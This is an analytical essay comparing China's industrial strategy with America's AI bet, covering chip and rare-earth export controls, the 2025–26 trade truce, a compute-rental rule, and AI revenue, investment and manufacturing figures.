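Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that Xi does not expect AI to settle the contest soon. If he did, he would take the chips and worry about Huawei later. The refusal is better evidence of his timetable than of how important he thinks AI is.

It may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. Many Chinese companies rent Nvidia computing power from data centres in third countries, in what AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* calls a large grey market. The city of Beijing even subsidises foreign compute, refunding 40 percent of the cost of computing on Chinese chips and 30 percent on foreign ones. This favours Chinese chips only mildly, since a start-up with a full voucher would choose the foreign option if it were about 14 percent cheaper for the same job.

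In November 2026 Washington announced rules against the overseas rentals. If the rules work, refusing Nvidia's chips will harm Chinese labs much more, so whether Beijing keeps refusing them will be a better test of what Xi believes. If it does so while its labs fall further behind, it would be hard to argue that Beijing is secretly desperate for AI.

### Stockpiles and the Strait of Hormuz

China has also paid to protect its factories from interruptions. In the 2020 speech Xi told officials to be willing to spend money on reserves, including spare factory capacity as well as goods, and to prepare many times for disasters that might never come. The Five-Year Plan continues this policy with back-up industrial bases in the interior. Its targets for grain and energy production are binding on the government, while its target for digital industries is "anticipatory", meaning that planners expect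 to meet it mainly through markets.

The disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, then made the stockpiling look wise. Miller writes that the disruption resonated more strongly in Beijing than the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's Mythos model. He does not say how he knows this, and leaders anywhere would probably notice a threat to their oil supply before a software threat.

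The stockpiles are only modest evidence for the industrial theory. Japan and the United States also keep large oil reserves, and nobody takes this as evidence that they think industry decides national power. Hormuz also exposed a weakness in relying on factories, since China's factories run partly on imports that pass through straits it doesn't control. Xi seems to have concluded that supplies matter, but the stockpiles don't show whether they matter more than AI.

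### Manus, passports and labs that want AGI

Some of Beijing's conduct suggests much more concern about AI, since it has taken steps that governments rarely take over an ordinary industry. Miller reports that Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a popular AI application with Chinese founders, even though the company had moved to Singapore. He also mentions reports that the authorities are holding leading AI researchers' passports to stop them from travelling without permission.

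But Manus made an agent that carried out tasks using other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, rather than frontier models of its own. Blocking the sale therefore protected the application of AI, which is the part Beijing says it cares about most. China also restricts exports of technology for making batteries and processing rare earths, so its treatment of Manus may show only that it now counts AI among its strategic industries. If the reports are right, the travel limits are stronger evidence, because what leading researchers know is useful mainly for building better models.

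Several Chinese labs do say they want AGI. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu, another Beijing start-up, have both called AGI their mission and expect to reach it by scaling up language models, much as American labs do. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI. State-backed funds from several cities have invested in Zhipu, so public money is supporting at least one attempt to build it. But officials can invest in a company for its useful products without sharing its founder's ambitions, as many American investors presumably do.

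The largest effort is the drive for domestic chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. It is weak evidence of a hidden race for AGI, because it began before ChatGPT and because cars, phones and missiles also need chips. China founded its two largest chipmakers in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. American controls made the effort much more urgent, but a government would react that way whether it feared for its factories, its AI labs or both.

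### Three explanations of the same conduct

Beijing may favour industry because it believes industrial output is decisive for national power. It may instead be adapting to a shortage of chips, or it may take AI more seriously than it admits. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about what China would do.

| | If Beijing believes in industry | If it is making do with few chips | If it secretly expects AI to be decisive | What happened |
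|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it began to stress factories and applications | Before the 2022 chip controls | After them | At any time | Before them |
| Its response to better Nvidia chips | Refuse them if they threaten Chinese chipmakers | Buy them | Buy as many as possible | Refused the H200 |
| Its policy on publishing strong models | Allow it | Allow it | Restrict it | Encourages it |
| How it treats AI companies and researchers | Like those in other strategic industries | Keep them in China | Guard them more closely than any others | Blocked the Manus sale and reportedly limits travel |

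The chip shortage explains the behaviour of Chinese companies better than that of the government. Chinese labs compress their models and rent Nvidia chips abroad because they want more compute than they can get. But the government's interest in applied AI is older than the shortage. American Affairs traces it to the "Internet Plus" plan of 2015, which emphasised AI in cars, factories and homes when Chinese companies could still buy any chip they liked. If the government favoured applied AI only because chips were scarce, it would also have welcomed Nvidia's H200, and it did not.

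It is harder to rule out that Beijing secretly believes AI is decisive, because a secret programme would leave few traces. According to American Affairs, there are new reasons to think that party officials take superintelligence seriously. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should together keep AI under human control. His statement could reflect real alarm about powerful AI, or ordinary diplomacy from the country that is behind in AI.

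Two things make it unlikely that Beijing secretly believes superintelligence will be decisive. A state racing for superintelligence would need enormous numbers of chips, but China declined the H200, one of the best it could get. Such a state would also have good reason to stop its labs from releasing open models, which anyone can study and copy, yet Beijing has let them do so. Defenders of the secret-belief explanation could answer that the labs may publish only their second-best work, or that open models weaken American companies more than they help them, but neither answer explains why China declined the H200.

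A belief in industrial output best explains Beijing's actions, provided that it includes a belief in AI. Xi's government expects AI to transform the economy, but gradually and largely through the products China makes, and it will accept slower progress in frontier AI to protect domestic suppliers. This differs slightly from the view Miller attributes to the government, because nothing in the record shows Xi choosing factories over AI when he could have had both.

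Beijing's view may not be settled either. American Affairs argues that the central government has not yet committed to one approach to AI and is letting several develop at once. The supply of domestic chips will eventually make its choice clearer. If Huawei can produce them in large numbers and Beijing still sends most of them to factories, cars and robots, Miller will look right. If Beijing instead moves from feasibility studies to building very large training clusters, the chip shortage will have mattered more than its preference for applications suggested.

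## Who had the leverage in the fights over rare earths and chips?

Since the end of 2024, China has withheld minerals and magnets from the United States, which has withheld chips and a few other goods from China. Each government had to decide what to give up to get its supplies back. These fights are the most direct test so far of the industrial theory's claim that a country can coerce a richer rival by withholding parts.

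### From gallium to Busan

On 2 December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration tightened its chip controls. Among other changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American authority over chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make outside the United States. The next day Beijing banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials such as synthetic diamond, all of which have military uses. It also began checking graphite exports more strictly.

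China's ban on exporting minerals such as gallium and antimony to the United States did not make Washington reconsider. China's control over the supply of these minerals varied widely. It produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025 but mined only 36 percent of the antimony, according to American estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Traders also routed Chinese antimony to American buyers through Thailand and Mexico.

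In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing found a stronger chokepoint. It began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. These include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, and yttrium and scandium, which aerospace companies and chipmakers use. By mid-April, the US and China each had tariffs above 100 percent on the other's goods.

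In May the two governments agreed to cut the tariffs for 90 days, but the agreement nearly collapsed at once. Kelly and Hirson's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* recounts that Washington warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's chips violated American export controls, and Beijing responded by tightening rare-earth licences. Washington then cut off supplies of ethane and aircraft parts. China sent the United States only 46.4 tonnes of magnets that month, about 8 percent of the usual amount, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). In June negotiators in London agreed that China would issue licences faster and the United States would lift its newest restrictions.

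The next round began on 29 September 2025, when Washington issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then, American restrictions on a blacklisted company did not automatically cover its subsidiaries. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more blacklisted companies. Two blacklisted companies with stakes of 30 and 20 percent would meet that threshold, according to The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026).

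Ten days later Beijing answered with a much broader set of rare-earth controls. It added five elements and claimed authority over foreign factories. A company that made magnets outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export them if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Washington had long claimed similar authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and three weeks later he and Xi agreed on the truce in Busan.

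### How a licence can stop a factory

A government that requires export licences can stop a foreign factory through delay alone, even if it approves every application. A Chinese magnet maker has to apply to the Commerce Ministry for a licence, and its customer has to explain what it will make with the magnets and who will use the product. The ministry has up to 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide. If a factory has a four-week supply of magnets when the controls begin, and its supplier applies that day, the factory will stand idle for five weeks if the ministry takes the full nine to approve the application.

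In April 2025 the delays were often longer, because customers worldwide needed their first licence at the same time. China's total magnet exports fell by 74 percent in the year to May (Keen and Georges, 2026, *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026*). Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week in May.

Licensing is more flexible than a ban. Officials can approve magnets for washing machines and refuse them for missiles, or approve one country's applications quickly and another's slowly. Deliberate delays are hard to prove. Officials also learn from the applications which foreign companies use which magnets.

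The licences also make foreign factories less competitive. At the end of September 2026, dysprosium oxide cost about 16 times as much in Europe as in China, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence data in Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). The European price averaged $3,500 a kilogram that month. If a kilogram of magnets needs 30 grams of the oxide, a European magnet maker would pay $105 for it and a Chinese competitor about $6. Estimates differ in this very small market, and Fastmarkets, another price-reporting company, had put the gap at about five times in late August. Even a fivefold gap gives a manufacturer a good reason to buy finished motors from China or move its factory there.

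The chipmaker Nexperia shows that a chokepoint needn't involve rare materials or difficult technology. The Dutch company, owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each. Modern cars contain hundreds of them. Washington blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have covered Nexperia too. The day after Washington issued the rule, the Dutch government gave itself the power to overturn decisions by Nexperia's managers, because it feared they would move technology and production out of Europe.

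Beijing responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's factories in China. The company makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sends about 70 percent of the chips to China for packaging, which means cutting up the wafers and sealing each chip in a case with metal contacts. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and by the end of the month Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it in a braking system, and the testing can take months.

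But the Chinese packaging plant also depended on Europe, and in late October Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending it wafers. China promised at Busan to let the exports resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. China had leverage because it owned one step in a long process, but only while its customers had no access to the other steps.

### What each side gave up

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out the American version of the Busan terms. The table compares the most important terms with the situation in early December 2026.

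| Measure | What changed at Busan | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | Beijing suspended them for a year | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | Beijing promised easier licences for American customers | Still in force |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Beijing suspended it for about a year | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
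| The US Affiliates Rule | Washington suspended it for a year | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| US tariffs over the drug fentanyl | Washington cut them from 20 to 10 percent | Void since a Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 |
| US controls on advanced chips | None | Looser for the H200, tighter for data centres abroad |

China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028, roughly what it had bought before the trade war. Both sides suspended fees on each other's ships.

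The main concessions on each side reversed very recent moves. When the presidents met, the Affiliates Rule was 31 days old, and China's new rare-earth controls were 21 days old and mostly not yet in force. In that respect, the truce returned both countries to their positions in early September.

The exchange was still unusual for Washington, which had treated security controls like the Affiliates Rule as non-negotiable. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), Washington suspended the rule in return for China's suspension of its rare-earth restrictions. The Wire China (2025) makes the stronger claim that the new Chinese restrictions "forced Washington to delay a major export control expansion". The Affiliates Rule remains in the regulations, and Washington can bring it back without further notice.

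China kept more of its controls than the White House had claimed. In its summary of the truce, the White House said China would issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments to a customer, and that this amounted to removing the controls China had imposed since 2023. But the April 2025 controls on magnets and heavy rare earths were still in force when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Rapp and Yoeli, 2026, *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it*).

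After that summit, the White House announced that China would address shortages of four metals, including yttrium and scandium. The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reports that China's summary did not mention rare earths. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg found few other trade results besides two new boards for discussing trade and investment.

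Xi went to Washington in September 2026, and the two governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January. They also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. China said it would import American coal in 2027 and 2028, but The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) puts the amount at about 2 percent of China's coal imports.

### Magnet shipments under the truce

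China has restored most of its magnet trade with the United States. The Business Times' *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026) reports that exports averaged 479 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026, against 586 tonnes from 2022 to 2024. MiningMX reports 512 tonnes for August, 20 percent less than in July, which implies about 640 tonnes in July. The average for the first eight months was therefore about 503 tonnes a month, 14 percent below the 2022 to 2024 average.

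It is hard to know how much of the shortfall Beijing intended. Officials at the White House and the trade representative's office think China is not keeping to the agreement as they understand it. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) supports them by contrasting the shortfall with China's magnet exports to the world as a whole, which reached record levels in the first half of the year. The research firm Capital Economics also thinks China has been slowing licence approvals to test the limits of the truce.

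However, some American companies no longer want Chinese magnets. Realtid's *Trots avtal* reports a US-China Business Council survey of 134 companies, in which 29 percent had begun switching to suppliers outside China and another 47 percent were looking but had not found a workable alternative. The customs figures also leave out magnets that arrive inside finished motors and other products.

Total tonnage probably understates the shortage for the companies most affected. According to Investing News Network, neodymium and praseodymium, which go into ordinary magnets, were so plentiful outside China in the third quarter that their price fell below the Pentagon's guaranteed minimum. In the same months, the price of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, reached a record. A loudspeaker maker can therefore get what it needs, but a company that makes motors for high-temperature uses, such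 as in fighter jets, may not.

China's separate ban on exports for American military use also remains in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, stresses that Beijing has suspended some restrictions on the US without dismantling its system of export controls (Voice of America, 2026).

### The limit of 760 chips

Many Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. American controls left this gap because they governed where a chip went but not who used it over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that these rentals would provide about 24 percent of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31 percent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

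Washington moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to several data centres together if they share work and data as one system.

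A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, does about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its score is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The limit of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

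DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips as fast as the H100 at this kind of arithmetic. The same job would take about 153 days on 760 chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level that Kaplan said most of Anthropic's 2026 models had stayed below, would take around ten years on 760 H100s working at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run its products and test ideas, but not enough in one place to train a model on the scale of the largest American ones.

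AnJie Broad, a Chinese law firm, finds it unclear in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) whether the rule's limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If ten companies each rented 100 H100s, each would be far below the limit, but together they would be about 30 percent above it. A company might also split its rentals among unconnected data centres. That could work for answering users' questions, but training a large model requires fast connections between the chips.

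Washington also tried to make evasion harder. Suppliers now need licences for most advanced chips they send to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the amount of compute, unless the customer is American. The rule also covers data centres that train models for Chinese companies, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. Officials may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

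But the rule has exceptions, and Washington may enforce it loosely. The rule exempts systems that only recommend videos or products, provided the company files a notice, and officials will judge licence applications case by case (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

If Washington cut off every rental, China would lose 24 percent of its total compute. That would widen the American lead from Wang's estimate of seven to one to about nine to one, if his estimate counts rented chips as Chinese.

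### Who backed down?

The argument that China's magnets forced Washington to back down relies on two episodes in 2025. In May and again in the autumn, the US added restrictions, China held back rare earths or threatened to, and the US withdrew some of its new measures within about a month. American chip controls have never made Beijing back down in the same way, and the licence requirements China introduced in April 2025 are still in force. Kelly and Hirson write that China "forced Trump to the negotiating table" by withholding rare earths and magnets, and Rapp and Yoeli also think these Chinese controls shifted leverage towards China.

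Trump might have backed down even without the magnet shortage, because he wanted soybean sales and a successful summit, and the trade war was also hurting American companies in other ways. But China's gallium ban closed no well-known factory and did not change US policy, while its magnet controls closed car plants and led to talks in London within weeks. This suggests that the magnet shortage influenced Trump's decision, although the comparison is rough because a different president was in office when China announced the gallium ban.

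China's supply of magnets gave it much less leverage over the export controls that Washington cared about most. The restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place throughout 2025, even while American factories were short of magnets. The Trump administration later loosened the chip restrictions for the H200, but Beijing turned that chip down, so China is very unlikely to have been demanding it in return for magnets.

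Washington then issued the remote-access rule during the truce. The day after the announcement, China's Commerce Ministry called the rule a departure from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The terms the White House published after Busan include no promise to stop adding chip controls, though the presidents may have reached an understanding in private.

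China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. Instead, it extended the suspension three days before the deadline. Around the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis says that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best hope of doing so.

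Chinese analysts describe this restraint as patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, says in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that China is waiting to see what the US decides to do and still has many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says China "retains a re-escalation switch". People close to the government would probably say this whether China felt strong or weak, but waiting makes sense while nobody knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. Beijing also has reason to hold back from cutting off magnet supplies, because the threat loses some of its force each time it is carried out. Xi is also preparing for a party congress in 2027 and would rather not have a trade war at the same time.

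Even so, the threat of a magnet cutoff did not stop Washington from restricting about a quarter of China's compute. In October 2025 Beijing had responded within ten days to a much less direct threat to its AI companies. Either China is less willing to use its rare earths as leverage than it was then, or it thinks it can still get the rule softened by talking to Trump. Trump gave it some reason to think so on 23 November, when Jensen Huang, who opposes strict chip controls, returned as Nvidia's chief executive with the president's support.

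Counting concessions also somewhat overstates China's leverage, because the two countries use their controls for different purposes. Beijing restricts magnets mainly to make Washington change its policy, so the restrictions fail if the policy stays the same. Washington restricts advanced chips mainly to slow China's AI development, which the controls can do even if Beijing concedes nothing. Someone who believes the AI theory could conclude from the truce that the US gave up some tariffs and a rule about subsidiaries but kept the controls that would decide the contest.

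China bargained more successfully than the United States in 2025. It got Washington to put aside a new security rule in return for restoring only part of the magnet supply that China had cut off. This supports the industrial theory's claim that cheap parts can restrain a richer country, but gives much less support to the stronger claim that control of supplies outweighs a lead in AI. Withholding magnets slowed the growth of American controls for about a year, but it did not get Chinese companies the chips and equipment that existing controls deny them.

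The truce has held since the Shenzhen summit, but both sides have put more pressure on it. After Washington proposed its overcapacity tariffs on 25 November, China's Commerce Ministry said it reserved the right to respond, and on 30 November Beijing announced export licences for some robots. Trump has said that Xi will come to the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a preview on a German investment site, lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan as likely topics for their talks. Unless the two sides extend them again, the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and of China's October 2025 controls end on 10 January, more than five weeks before the deadline for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Xi will therefore probably have to decide whether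 to keep the truce before he knows how much compute China will lose under the new rule.

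## How much economic strength has each bet produced?

The two bets are easiest to compare as shares of GDP. The AI figures below use the IMF's GDP forecasts for 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* provides the estimates of AI sales and investment, and the other figures come from official statistics.

| Share of GDP | United States | China | How firm is the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
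| Sales of leading AI developers | 0.3% | 0.05% | Recent sales, scaled up to a year |
| AI investment, 2026 | 2.5% | 0.6% | Estimate for a year still under way |
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | 10% | 25% | Observed |
| Balance of trade in goods, 2025 | −4% | +6% | Observed |

Factories account for a far larger share of China's economy than AI companies do of America's. But China spent decades building its factories, while ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. Manufacturing's share of the Chinese economy was also higher in 2006, at about 32 percent, than it is today, at 25 percent, so the current share doesn't show how much Xi's policies have added. It is fairer to compare how much each bet contributes to growth.

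### Is the revenue gap 100 times or 10?

Miller wrote in his June Financial Times column that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had 100 times the revenue of China's leading AI start-ups. That was about right for 2025. Zhipu and MiniMax, two start-ups listed in Hong Kong, earned about $184 million between them that year, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took in roughly $4.8 billion in the third quarter alone, and a full year at that rate would be about 100 times the Chinese companies' total.

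By the summer of 2026, a broader count put the American companies' revenue at about ten times that of their Chinese rivals. Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports Rhodium's estimate that seven Chinese developers had annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $10.7 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Rhodium's count includes large technology companies that Miller left out. ByteDance, TikTok's creator, had about $4 billion and Alibaba $2.4 billion. Without those two, the American revenue is about 24 times as large. That is still a much smaller gap than Miller's, because the Chinese start-ups have grown so fast. Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August.

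Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it was a year earlier. But Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144 to 47 percent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports faster growth at OpenAI but notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months, and that the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below the company's projections.

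Chinese AI is so cheap that its revenue also understates how much people use it. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) puts the cost of a task at 4 to 50 cents on Chinese models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's Claude. A Chinese company that charges 25 cents has to complete 12 tasks to earn what Anthropic earns from one at $3, so Chinese models could be doing as much work as American ones for a tenth of the revenue. Customers presumably pay more for Claude because it does some tasks better. Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers may pay the developer nothing. Some of these companies are American, such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS.

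Revenue is therefore a better measure of what AI companies can spend on their next models than of what AI does for a country. American companies lead on that measure. Rhodium estimates that Anthropic keeps about 65 percent of its sales after the direct costs of providing its service, compared with 45 percent at DeepSeek, 26 percent at Zhipu and 18 percent at MiniMax. But Chinese companies may be able to charge more. DeepSeek more than doubled its prices in August, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China’s AI commercialization?* that demand kept growing.

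### How much of American growth comes from AI?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. The government had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and stronger investment in AI and software. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the first estimate already showed investment in computers and related equipment growing at a rate of 37.4 percent.

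Economists disagree widely about how much AI has contributed to this growth. Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026 (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular*). The IMF estimates 0.5 points for 2025 (Gulf News, *IMF says AI could transform economic policy*). Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo puts the recent contribution at 1.3 points (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). The China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, projects nearly 1.3 points for the United States in 2026 and less than 0.4 for China (The Korea Times, *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, 2026).

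Most of the disagreement probably comes from how economists treat imports. If an American company buys a $100 server that contains $80 of foreign parts, investment rises by $100 but American output rises by only $20. Capital Economics expects the big cloud companies to double their spending to about $800 billion this year. The extra $400 billion is about 1.3 percent of a $31 trillion economy, so the highest estimates are roughly what you get by counting every dollar as American output. The same method gives about 0.34 percentage points for China, close to the think tank's figure. CSIS's calculation that American growth in early 2025 was only 0.1 percent without computer equipment and software has the same flaw, because it removes the investment but not the imports that went into it.

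AI's contribution to American growth can also be understated. Buying a foreign server doesn't shrink the economy, because the server also counts as American investment, which cancels out the subtraction for imports. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* mistakenly concludes that AI is holding the economy back, citing an estimate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off American growth in the third quarter. Much of the money spent on this equipment does go to factories in Asia, however.

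Data centres also compete with other investment. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at a rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, and that builders in some areas cannot find workers. If data centres draw workers and money away from houses and factories, even 0.3 points could overstate what AI investment has added.

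China's AI investment is still much smaller than America's. Rhodium forecasts $139 billion for the whole of 2026, about 17 percent of the American figure. The Chinese think tank's full-year forecast, which also includes the cost of training and running models, is $220 billion, about a quarter of its total for the US. Rhodium expects China's investment to double from 2025, helped by more domestic chips and by shipments of Nvidia's H200 from August. If those shipments went ahead, Beijing's refusal of the H200 was less complete than Miller thought in June, and so is weaker evidence of what Xi believes.

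### Little sign of higher productivity

Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone finds a use for them, but the AI theory requires AI to make the rest of the economy more productive. The best recent American evidence comes from four economists at the Federal Reserve. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. American productivity has grown faster lately, but the economists think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. The IMF thinks early use of AI may explain part of the pickup.

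The Fed economists did most of their analysis in June 2026, before companies had the latest models. Their result also doesn't show which forecast is right, because it fits both a small effect and a large one that comes later. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent over ten years is less than 0.07 points a year, far too little to notice in quarterly figures that often move by a whole point. Anthropic calculated an extra 1.8 points a year, which would be easy to notice, and the data suggest that gains of that size have not occurred.

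One reason to expect a delay is that most American companies use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues. The surveys that compare the two countries mostly don't measure how heavily people use AI, and which country leads in number of users depends on whether they are counted in total or as a share of the population. Microsoft's estimates imply about 58 million working-age users in the United States and 150 million in China, but a larger share of the American population uses AI. That share matters more for output per worker, while the larger Chinese total gives China's companies more customers and data.

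### Paying for the data centres

AI investment far exceeds AI revenue in both countries. The combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic equal about 13 percent of American AI investment this year, although this leaves out what Microsoft, Google and Amazon earn from AI. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the figure for the seven Chinese developers is under 8 percent.

OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic lost only $567 million, but it has promised to spend about $895 billion, or 13 times its current annual sales, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About half of that spending falls before the end of 2030, according to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026).

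Large technology companies first paid for the boom out of their profits, but now they increasingly borrow. Rhodium found that five American companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. Their net borrowing rose from $90 billion to $163 billion over the same periods. Six American companies have also committed about $1.2 trillion to data-centre leases, including more than $820 billion for leases that have not yet begun (Caixin Global (2026)). The companies will have to repay their loans and pay rent even if revenue comes late.

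Stephen Brown of Capital Economics thinks major AI companies would need $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to justify this spending, which he considers very unlikely. OpenAI and Anthropic together now bring in $108 billion a year, and their sales would have to grow by nearly 80 percent a year for five years to reach $2 trillion. The required growth would be lower if other companies' AI sales were included. Anthropic grew much faster than 80 percent in the past year, but few companies of any size have kept up that pace for five years.

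A slump in AI spending might do little direct damage. Capital Economics estimates that a 10 percent annual fall would cut American growth by only about 0.1 points, partly because foreign suppliers would lose much of the business. The larger danger is that share prices would fall and wealthy households would spend less. The National Memo calculates that total American wages, adjusted for inflation, rose only 0.6 percent in a year, too little to explain consumer spending that grew at a 3.8 percent rate. The country's dependence on a few companies increases the danger. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution, counts a dozen American companies worth more than $1 trillion and none in China.

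Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, replies that AI is well financed and that rich investors would step in if a company got into trouble. A rescue might keep the data centres running, but it would not restore the spending of people whose shares had lost value.

China has signs of an AI bubble too. Investors value Moonshot at 50 times its annual revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with about 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that money has come in faster than the industry can absorb it, and compares this to the state funding that built China's solar and electric-car industries. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that a Communist Party publication has warned about data centres without enough demand. China's AI investment is smaller than that of the United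 States, so a crash would probably do less damage to the wider economy.

### A third of the world's factories

Estimates of China's share of world manufacturing value added range from about 28 percent to a third, depending on the prices and exchange rates used. The American share is about 17 percent. But American manufacturing still produces about two and a half times as much per person.

China's lead is larger in many of the products its government favours. The International Energy Agency estimates that China makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries and over 70 percent of its electric cars. In 2024 China built about 31 million vehicles of all kinds, a third of the world total and three times American production. Its shipyards build more than half of the world's commercial ships by tonnage, while American yards build about 0.1 percent.

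Chinese factories are also automating faster. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined, and about 34,000 in the United States. China already had five times as many robots in use as the United States, and the gap was growing.

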